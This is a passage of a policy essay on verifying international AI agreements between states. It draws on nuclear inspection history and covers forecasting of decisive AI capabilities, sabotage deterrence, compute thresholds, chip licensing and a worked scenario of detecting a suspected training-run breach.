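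Detailed declarations help inspectors even when a state lies. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. If a state must list every chip, its owner and its location, lying likewise requires it to invent many details that other records may contradict.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system for inspecting AI whose inspectors already have the authority to do more. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. After the shock of Iraq, the IAEA could quickly begin using some powers it already had on paper, such as taking environmental samples. But the wider access in the Additional Protocols required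 each state's consent, which many states have still not given.

With that preparation, and with secure ways to check chips, Baker expects the main obstacles to AI verification to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. The disclosed nuclear bases make this comparison persuasive on secrecy, but it is less persuasive on speed because nuclear inspectors rely on physical facts about their material that have no equivalent in AI.

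If a state removes 25 kilograms of uranium from a store, an inspector can find the loss by weighing what remains. Copying a trained model leaves the original file unchanged, so checking that file would not reveal the copy. Removing chips does leave a shortfall, as with uranium, and inspectors can give chips serial numbers to stop a state from borrowing replacements for a visit. But a chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine that makes the product.

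The same difference rules out a method that worked well for missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They never had to look inside the workshops, and because they were always there, the Soviets had no gap between visits to exploit. A guard at a data centre's gate could stop a lorry full of chips but would not see a finished model being sent out over a cable.

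Nuclear inspectors can also keep the same one-month goal for decades, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb and the time needed to shape it change slowly, if at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly argue that chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 largely still work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

An AI inspectorate could not adopt the one-month goal, because nobody has measured an AI equivalent of conversion time. Even a correct estimate would soon be out of date. In Gan's scenario, for example, the time needed to catch up falls by more than half within two years.

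## Whether a state can choose when a decisive AI capability appears

Iraq could plan around an inspection date because its scientists knew what material they had and roughly what work a bomb required. A state planning a surprise with AI would have less to go on. To choose when a decisive capability appears, it needs five conditions to hold together:

1. It can predict when the capability will arrive.
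2. Its preparation is lawful or hidden.
3. The last step takes less time than other governments need to detect it and respond.
4. It can find out whether the system works without running tests that give it away.
5. It can put the system into service before its rivals adapt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that such a capability might bring. At the lower level, a state could subdue opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, the state could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every enemy submarine or stopping every missile. Several of the five conditions are much harder to meet at the higher level.

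### Predicting the date

Two measures from 2026 give opposite impressions of how predictable AI progress is. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best like-for-like score rose from 0.50% at its release in March to 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose more gradually, from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

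The two records are more compatible than they look. If the ARC-AGI-3 score is treated as a chance of success, the odds of success were 1 to 199 in March, about 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They grew roughly threefold a month up to 24 July and nearly fourfold over the next six weeks, to 3 September. A fairly steady improvement can therefore look like a jump on a single test. But in March there was only one score, so nobody could have estimated a trend from it.

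A military planner using the smoother index faces a different problem, because nobody knows which value corresponds to a decisive weapon. The state might believe it needs a model that scores between 180 and 210 points. At 14 to 16 points a year, the best models would reach that range between ten months and three years after September 2026. That window is far too wide for the state to time a violation between quarterly inspections.

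Forecasts can improve as a project nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could accurately forecast the time remaining, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A state could likewise run small, permitted experiments until its estimate was accurate enough, and only then violate the limit.

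A state trying to time a violation would also benefit if its rivals forecast badly. When the Soviet Union first exploded an atomic bomb, in August 1949, intelligence analysts had not expected it to do so for at least another five years, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. They treat unexpected timing as a distinct kind of technological surprise, because governments may know that a technology is coming and still be unprepared when it arrives.

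How AI improves will affect how well anyone can forecast it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, says progress may be gradual, abrupt or "spiky", with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. Spiky progress would be hard to plan around, because one new skill would reveal little about the next. But Pruet and colleagues observe that models have so far tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing together.

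### Preparing out of sight

Preparation is the easiest part of timing a violation. A forbidden project needs the same chips, data and staff as a commercial one, and other governments may miss a well-hidden site. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney expects outsiders to have even more trouble telling which algorithms a known site is running as companies keep their most advanced models in-house for longer.

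Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could not tell its civilian uses from its military ones without intruding on both economic and military secrets. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

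People are the main threat to secrecy. Delaney thinks a few spies inside a rival's leading project would give a state decent knowledge of the project's abilities and plans. Hendrycks and colleagues say a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A government team that expected foreign spies would presumably keep its plans off Slack, so a flaw there would not expose them.

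### How fast the last step could be

The fastest proposed route to a decisive capability is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole process became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that speed, the six-month breakout in the earlier example would take about 18 days, less than the month governments needed just to agree on what the evidence meant.

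AI already does some of this work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent evidence. They also do not imply anything like a tenfold acceleration. If AI did a fraction f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the gain would be:

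**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)**

If AI did 26% of the work, the work would go 1.35 times as fast, and six months of it would take about four and a half. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The formula leaves out the help that AI gives people with their own share, which would increase the speed-up, and the time that experiments and training take on the chips, which would limit it.

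The Epoch index is evidence against a large acceleration so far. AI did more of the research in the year to September 2026, yet the top score rose at about the same rate as before. The effect may be too recent to show up, or new ideas may be getting harder to find.

Direct evidence is limited, and Pruet and colleagues report that systematic research on how leading models affect science is still scarce. Sceptics point to basic weaknesses in the models and to evidence that science becomes less productive as the number of papers grows. Optimists expect AI to connect separate fields and to automate the cycle of proposing, running and evaluating experiments.

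A very fast last step would also be hard to control, and a state that lost control of its system could not choose when to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result if people start a recursion at full speed, because nobody can safely rehearse its later stages.

### Testing without giving the system away

The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the RAND collection, doubts that any AI could give a state justified confidence in a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. If the operation had 1,000 independent steps that all had to succeed, and each worked 99.9% of the time, the plan would work only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, each step would have to work about 99.99% of the time.

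Fearon's deeper objection is that the attacker could not know these figures. No state can rehearse a strike on its enemy's entire arsenal, and a simulation depends on assumptions that only a real strike could test. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys and moving its forces at random. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data for such a strike.

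The state may not know how capable its own model is. On its launch day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate. A secret programme also has fewer outsiders to catch errors in its assessments.

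Some weapons do not need a visible test. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without publicly testing any of them. But the South Africans knew from other countries' experience that nuclear weapons worked.

A narrow cyberweapon is also easy to test in private. A state can buy the same servers as its target, build a copy of the network and attack it in a sealed laboratory. But it cannot copy every recent change or every backup that the target has kept secret. Fearon adds that two states that can penetrate each other's systems may lose confidence in their own operations, because neither knows what the other has already compromised.

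### Fielding it before rivals adapt

A new weapon also has to reach the forces that will use it. Fearon expects delays between an AI system's idea and its military use, because people must design production lines, build the equipment and train with it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

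Rivals may have time to respond to a new military capability. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for Perry World House, argues that war limits the advantage of moving first. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and nets. Each side mainly targets whatever gives the other an advantage, so even a superior system needs constant replacement, and the rate of production limits what it can achieve. Weisiger also expects the first military systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find.

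Nuclear weapons limit the advantage further. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk. Even if missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle warheads into its opponent's territory.

Some defences take much longer to change. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. That would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. The Navy could not redesign the fleet that quickly. But the attacker would also need time to build its sensors and install them across the oceans.

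A cyberattack comes closest to meeting this condition because it needs no factory. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in the short run if its AI removed every enemy intrusion from its own networks and disabled the enemy's command systems at the same time. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people in cyber operations, but he expects physically isolated systems to survive such an attack.

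Secret testing is the hardest of the five conditions to meet when the goal is a strategic monopoly. A state with a poor forecast can finish the system first and then choose when to act. It may be able to shorten production by lawfully stockpiling drones or chips. But the more of an opponent's defences a system must defeat, the less of the operation the state can rehearse, and a faster model does not change that. Testing is easier for a limited cyberattack, and predicting when the capability will be ready may be the harder problem.

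### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Other governments may act before they know whether a rival's plan would work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any AI project that looks like an attempt at a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

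1. Spies read developers' messages and gather information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training, so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks damage data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the sites.
5. The attacker strikes many sites or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

If this threat is credible, a state has less reason to try for a monopoly, because it expects to lose the project before finishing it. Covert sabotage would also make it harder to predict when the capability would appear. Training results vary even without interference, so a state with a disappointing model might not know whether it had been unlucky or an enemy had tampered with the data.

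Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a state could escape by moving its computers underground. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers could still reach it afterwards.

To stop the project by sabotage, a rival has to find it, recognise its purpose and damage it before the model is ready. This is plausible for a vast desert complex that satellites can easily observe, but much less so for a smaller cluster inside a building that resembles a factory. Sabotage also comes too late if the state has already copied the finished model elsewhere.

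Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states should not rely on espionage alone. They want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it is building a destabilising model. They think such inspections could help in the far future, when AI development needs fewer or less centralised computers. But the compute needed for a given model could fall tenfold in seven months to two years at the efficiency gains cited earlier, so inspections may be needed much sooner.

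MAIM is therefore a poor substitute for verification when a state times its violation well. A state planning sabotage needs much of the same evidence as an inspector, and a mistake could start a war. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, would tie threats of force to agreed safety and security standards, so that a state would know which violations could bring an attack instead of guessing what its rivals found alarming.

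### The decision to attack early

A preventive attack aims to weaken an opponent before it becomes more dangerous. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the race for AGI would lead to war only if AI gave leaders a motive to use force and they concluded that an attack was worth the likely losses. He thinks discussions of AI often focus on the motive and neglect the decision to attack.

China might prefer to let American companies develop AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would damage the research it hoped to exploit. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. However, he thinks leaders' beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how quickly it will be absorbed matter more than the facts. A government may attack if it wrongly believes that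 a rival is about to become invincible.

Pruet and colleagues describe the choice with two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. If AI brings benefits gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it brings a decisive advantage abruptly, waiting may be worse. When an attack would certainly stop the leader, the weaker country gains by attacking if:

**p × L > C**

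Here p is the chance that the leader would gain and use a decisive advantage if it were not attacked, L is what the weaker country would lose if that happened, and C is what it would lose by attacking. If C is 30% of L, the weaker country should attack when p is above 30%. p must be higher to justify an attack that might fail or would delay the leader by only a year.

Estimates of p differ widely. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would have more than a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. That chance is not quite p, because the country might choose not to use its advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because almost none of the proposed weapons could reliably prevent nuclear retaliation. Under the assumptions above, Delaney's estimate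 could justify an attack, but the reader's could not.

Neither estimate comes from data on comparable events. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the reasoning behind the higher one, which is that AGI would automate most labour, large numbers of AI systems would speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting economic and technological lead would turn into military superiority. They question whether winning the race would let a state dominate the losers. Fearon and Weisiger point out that better technology does not necessarily let a state control a well-armed opponent.

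In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but warn that rivals may act on the fear of one. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme on the likelihood of preventive war and RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the other. Weisiger sees little reason for such a war, or even for great secrecy, if leaders share his view that the first mover's gains would be limited.

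A leading state could try to prevent an attack by defending its laboratories, threatening retaliation or reassuring its rivals. Patell and Guest find two problems with reassurance. The state may lose little by breaking a promise compared with what it could gain once it has overwhelming power. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders are replaced and power may change their aims. Both problems get worse if rivals suspect that the state can choose its moment in secret. But rivals who are merely unsure of its abilities and intentions may need less reassurance than those who expect it to dominate them.

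### When disclosure raises the risk

More information does not always make a race safer. In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show when disclosure helps and when it makes matters worse.

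Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a capability, x, and decides how much to invest in safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The chance that the first state wins is:

**e^(m × k₁) ÷ [e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)]**

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose performance is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η, called enmity, measures how much the state minds losing.

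If both states know each other's capabilities and even the smallest lead guarantees victory, the leader's best safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 or more allows complete safety, a lead of 0.45 brings a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings a 90% chance.

Disclosure therefore reduces the danger when it reveals a wide gap and increases it when it reveals a close race. In an example with high enmity that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability when m, which reflects how much small leads matter, is above about 6. When m is lower, public information is safer.

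They illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed that the race was close. The United States then prioritized its own delayed project and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

Soviet secrecy about missiles led the United States to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned that their estimates were wrong, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

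These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the disaster in the model is an accident that harms everyone, not a surprise attack. The model still matters for verification because inspectors who publish exactly how close the race between two countries is could encourage both to take more risks. Evidence that each country is keeping the rules would not necessarily reveal who is ahead.

### Hiding a finished system

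A state that completes a forbidden system has to decide whether to reveal it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines this choice for "clandestine" military capabilities, meaning those that depend on secrecy. A state that reveals one may gain political influence, but its rivals can look for countermeasures. Keeping the capability secret preserves the surprise, but the state cannot use it to deter or intimidate rivals because they do not know that the balance of power has changed.

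The film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Green and Long (2017) discuss in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrates this problem. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country. It has not yet announced the machine, so the machine does not deter the attack that sets it off.

Green and Long find that, in a long peacetime competition, a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it may be able to duplicate that capability and its opponent may not be able to respond. They disagree with the common view that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may conceal a system to delay a rival's response, or reveal part of it so that the rival wastes money on defences.

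Whether a state would reveal or hide an AI capability would depend on what the system does. A program that exploits one flaw in a rival's network is worth hiding, because the rival could fix the flaw within days of learning about it. If a model keeps finding new flaws, the state could demonstrate one attack and keep the rest secret, which might deter its rival without giving up the whole advantage. A boast without a demonstration might only set off an arms race, as Khrushchev's missile boasts did.

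An arms-control agreement makes it more attractive for a state to hide a decisive AI system, because revealing it would mean admitting a violation and inviting sanctions, sabotage or a rival programme. A state that wanted only to deter an attack would have to weigh those risks against the protection it gained by revealing the system, while a state that wanted to win a war by surprise would have little reason to reveal it beforehand.

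But a hidden system loses value as rivals' systems improve. At the recent rate of 14 to 16 points a year on the Epoch index, rivals would close an eight-point lead in about six months. The state could not easily check whether its system still worked against their latest defences, since a live test might expose the system. The lead would last longer if the agreement held rivals back, so an undetected violator would gain most from a limit that everyone else obeyed.

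## Rules and monitoring that would leave less time to cheat, and their cost in secrecy

An agreement can leave a cheating state less time by exposing the violation sooner, speeding up the response, or making the forbidden work take longer. It can do this without capping anyone's AI. In Daley's US-China reference case, both states may train models as powerful as they like, as long as they declare and monitor every run above the compute threshold. He considers an agreement that only provides warning weaker than a cap but still useful, because development continues and each side gives up only the chance to surprise the other.

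National law in both countries would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it would ask for managed access, a visit in which the host limits what inspectors see. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. They would also need help from other countries, whose chips and cloud services could run the same training.

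### Fewer gaps between visits

A state that acts between visits relies on nobody measuring anything until the next one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore build an AI inspectorate around continuous monitoring and use visits as a backstop. Their proposal has three layers:

- A Global AI Monitoring Network collects power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and measurements that companies volunteer.
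- Inspectors go to a site when the data look wrong or a member state asks, and they visit the most important sites routinely.
- Unusual computing activity triggers a challenge inspection automatically, so no government has to accuse another.

Continuous measurement adds a lot of warning at a declared site. A state that knows the dates of quarterly visits can fit a two-month breakout between them, and random visits averaging four a year would expose it in only 41% of cases. A power meter would catch most concealed training within a day. The automatic trigger could also save weeks of diplomacy, because governments rarely demand challenge inspections. But someone has to decide how sensitive to make it. If it reacted to every five-minute alarm from the power meter, it would send inspectors to each innocent site about three times a day.

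The inspectorate would also need people who can judge an anomaly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Licences could make chips report more often. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. The chip must answer a fresh cryptographic challenge to renew the licence, so the operator cannot collect renewals in advance and then move the chip. A late request prompts an inspection. If each licence lasted a week, inspectors would learn of a missing chip within a week.

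But chips also stop responding because they break. If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips failed each year, that would be about ten a week. A state could remove a few working chips each week and report them as failures too, unless inspectors collected every chip reported as failed. Building licensing into chips would also require new chips, which would take at least a few years to replace those in use.

### Collecting evidence now and reading it later

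Inspectors can collect evidence and read it later. Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: a state applies the rule, commits itself to a record of what it did (for example, with a hash of the record), lets the other side check the record, and faces enforcement if the check fails. The checking state wants short delays between these moments, but the inspected state often prefers longer ones because holding its data back for a time eases its security concerns.

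An operator could commit to its training records every day but let inspectors read them only after six months. The delay would protect its newest methods, and the daily commitments would prevent it from rewriting the records in the meantime. But a state that needed six months to break out of the limits would have the prohibited model by the first check, and inspectors would discover the violation too late to prevent it.

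Both states may still want each side to be able to detect and answer cheating quickly. Neither could then gain from cheating for long, which would make cooperation more stable even between impatient governments.

One design would keep the model locked until the check is over:

1. Hardware at the data centre encrypts the finished model with two keys, one from each state.
2. The locked model goes to a neutral data centre that both states have examined.
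3. Tests there establish whether the model complies, without showing it to the inspectors.
4. If it passes, the checking state gives the owner its key.

The check would then always come before the model's first use, however fast the training was. The owner would also have a reason to clear up doubts quickly, because it would have paid for a model it could not yet use. But the lock works only on monitored hardware that nobody has broken into, and data may still leak out by an unexpected route.

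A rival could also withhold its key to a lawful model during a crisis. Harack and colleagues accept that, in the worst case, the agreement would end and the owner would have to retrain the model. A company might take that risk with a commercial product, but an air force is very unlikely to let its main rival decide when it may open its own targeting software.

### Slowing the final push

A state that has lawfully assembled its chips, data and staff has little left to do before it can start a banned training run, so an agreement needs to give warning before training begins. A rule requiring 60 days' notice of any large run would give the rival that warning if the state complied. If the state gave no notice and inspectors found the run, they would only have to show that it was above the threshold and undeclared.

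Even that may be difficult if the state divides the work among several companies or countries, because each part may then fall below the threshold. Daley notes that inspectors would have to add up the parts and establish who was responsible.

The length of the final push also depends on how many chips are ready to work together. A run that would take 100 days on 10,000 chips would take about ten days on 100,000. An agreement could therefore limit idle capacity by requiring operators to seal unused chips in their racks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals, each with its own identifier, as a precedent.

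For chips serving customers, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting outside connections. A group of, for example, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow line to the outside. The line could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site but would not have to see any code, and the limit would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

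A state that wanted to train on those chips would first have to rewire the site in front of the inspectors' cameras. If that took three weeks, the breakout would take three weeks longer, and the first evidence would appear when the rewiring began. The method would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, which researchers are trying to do. It would also cost companies money, because they could no longer move chips freely between serving customers and training.

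Governments can give inspectors more time without new technology by agreeing on their responses beforehand. In the earlier six-month example, governments took a month to assess the evidence and a month to respond, so inspectors had less than four months to find the violation. If prior agreement cut both steps to two weeks in total, inspectors would have five and a half months. For a four-month breakout, they would have three and a half months instead of two.

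States may still not keep a promise to respond. The Security Council took more than three years to penalise North Korea after the IAEA referred its case. The agreed response also has to be proportionate to the violation, because few governments would carry out a threat to end all trade over a handful of smuggled chips.

### One suspected breach, from signal to response

Suppose that the US-China agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. An American data centre with 10,000 chips has declared that it only serves customers, but it secretly begins a training run that will last 100 days. The secretariat can calculate how soon the site could cross the threshold:

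**days to threshold = threshold ÷ (chips × peak operations per chip per day × utilisation)**

With the chips from the earlier example, which can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, the answer is 23 days at 50% utilisation. If the chips somehow worked at their peak all the time, it would be just under 12. The case might then go as follows:

1. **Day 1.** The power meter picks up the rhythm of training. An automatic notice goes to the secretariat and both governments, and the operator must preserve network samples that it would normally delete within days.
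2. **Day 3.** The operator explains that it is fine-tuning a model for a customer and will stay below the threshold, which the agreement allows. The meter cannot measure the size of the job well enough to disprove this. The secretariat sets a deadline of day 11, before the site could possibly cross the threshold.
3. **Day 5.** The operator hands over signed records for 4,000 chips, and they support its account. It says that the other 6,000 are working for a defence contractor and that their records are secret.
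4. **Day 7.** The secretariat requests managed access. It does not ask for the contractor's code, only for permission to put the slow-line limit on the 6,000 chips. A program that answers requests would carry on, while a large training run would stall.
5. **Day 11.** If the operator has accepted the limit, inspectors can take several weeks over the remaining questions. If it has refused, the refusal counts as a significant breach.

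The consequences of a refusal would increase in stages. Daley suggests enhanced inspection and suspending reciprocal market access. China could also start preparing its own training run, with 89 days left before the American model was finished.

The response comes in time here mainly because detection is early. Even governments that needed two months to assess the evidence and respond would act by day 61. But on 30,000 chips the same run would take 33 days, and those governments would be four weeks late. The site could also cross the threshold in less than four days, so the secretariat would have to impose the temporary limit almost as soon as the meter triggered the alarm.

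The sequence could fail in several ways. The meter might be among the roughly one in eight that miss the best-concealed runs for a whole day. The operator might be innocent and lose a valuable contract. The 6,000 chips are the most likely obstacle, because the Pentagon could forbid any access to them, whatever they were being used for.

### Finding a model that already exists

Once a state has secretly finished training a forbidden model, other governments can no longer get warning of the training by measuring its data centres. They can still try to discover the model before the state uses it. If the state holds the model back for a crisis, they have time to do so, perhaps years.

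If training on monitored chips fooled inspectors at the time, they could later use better methods to find what they had missed in preserved power readings, network samples and chip certificates. The privacy rule described earlier, under which operators delete network samples after a few days, would destroy some of this evidence. Operators could instead keep the samples encrypted under two keys, so that neither state could open them alone. But spies could then try to steal the stored secrets, and records from declared sites would not help inspectors detect a run at a hidden one.

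Whistleblowers can report a hidden site, and the chance that somebody does grows the longer the state waits. Suppose that 300 people know about the model and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one reports it within two years. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. Rewards and asylum could make each person more likely to report, but a state can also keep the group small.

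*Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that a determined state could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggests regular in-person interviews. These would reach the staff of declared companies, but a state would be very unlikely to put the engineers of a secret military laboratory on the interview list.

### Rules that expire or fall behind

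A compute threshold becomes less protective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. The table shows how far the threshold would fall behind before each revision, at two of the rates cited earlier.

| Time between revisions | Needs fall 3 times a year | Needs fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times too high | 2.4 times too high |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
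| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | 7,776 times |

A treaty that revised its threshold every five years would protect nobody for most of that time. Revising it twice a year would keep the error below a factor of three at either rate. However, a state that benefits from an outdated threshold can block any revision that needs its consent. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the threshold automatically unless the parties agreed otherwise.

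A falling threshold covers more ordinary commercial work each year, so the cost of monitoring keeps rising. The threshold also misses improvements that need no new training run. Daley's example is reasoning models, which can gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question. He regards training compute as a good warning sign for the near term, but not a permanent one.

A state can also leave the treaty. A 12-month notice period would give its rivals an extra 12 months' warning if the departing state kept the rules until the period ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months would be too short for a rival that had to build a data centre, since even the fastest builds take about four months. If a state suspends its notice and later resumes it, the full period should start again, so that no state could withdraw on one day's notice as North Korea did in 2003.

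Monitoring should continue throughout the notice period, and for some time after an agreement with a fixed end date expires. Otherwise a state could use the last months to prepare unseen. But a departing state can disconnect the meters and expel the inspectors. Its rivals would know immediately that something was wrong, as they did with North Korea, but they couldn't see what it did next.

### What access gives away

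Almost every measure above lets a rival see more than it could before. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies two requirements for any agreement. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much about the inspected state's weaknesses that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

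They express the first requirement mathematically. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, an agreement can deter cheating only if:

**[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k**

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes work that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is how much more the cheat would gain from getting the weapon than from being caught, and k is the cost of the work. If S is 30, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 20%, τ must be at least 50% to deter cheating. If λ rises to 30% and nothing else changes, τ must be about 90%. Rivals therefore need more access to a state that can build the weapon faster.

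The formula assumes that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists. A state that finished a weapon and hid it could keep collecting its reward for apparent compliance, so the formula understates the monitoring needed against that strategy.

Coe and Vaynman find both requirements in very different disputes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Iraq's Special Security Office because it was responsible for hiding weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspections there even after it had suspended its programmes, and the United States took this as evidence that the programmes continued.

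Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Governments still agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections because the ships took years to build in open shipyards.

Lost secrecy can also give a state a reason to withdraw. In the model, a state can leave openly by ending the monitoring before it starts to arm, but it gains from this only if inspections have given its rival a military advantage. An inspection system that exposes too many weaknesses therefore gives a nervous government a reason to shut it down in a crisis, when other states most need the warning it provides.

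### Technology with many users

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that civilian use makes the problem worse in two ways. If inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, they need more access. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, each visit may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 kinds of weapons technology by these two criteria, and some changed category over time.

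| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits without intrusive inspection |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Satellites from 1970, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

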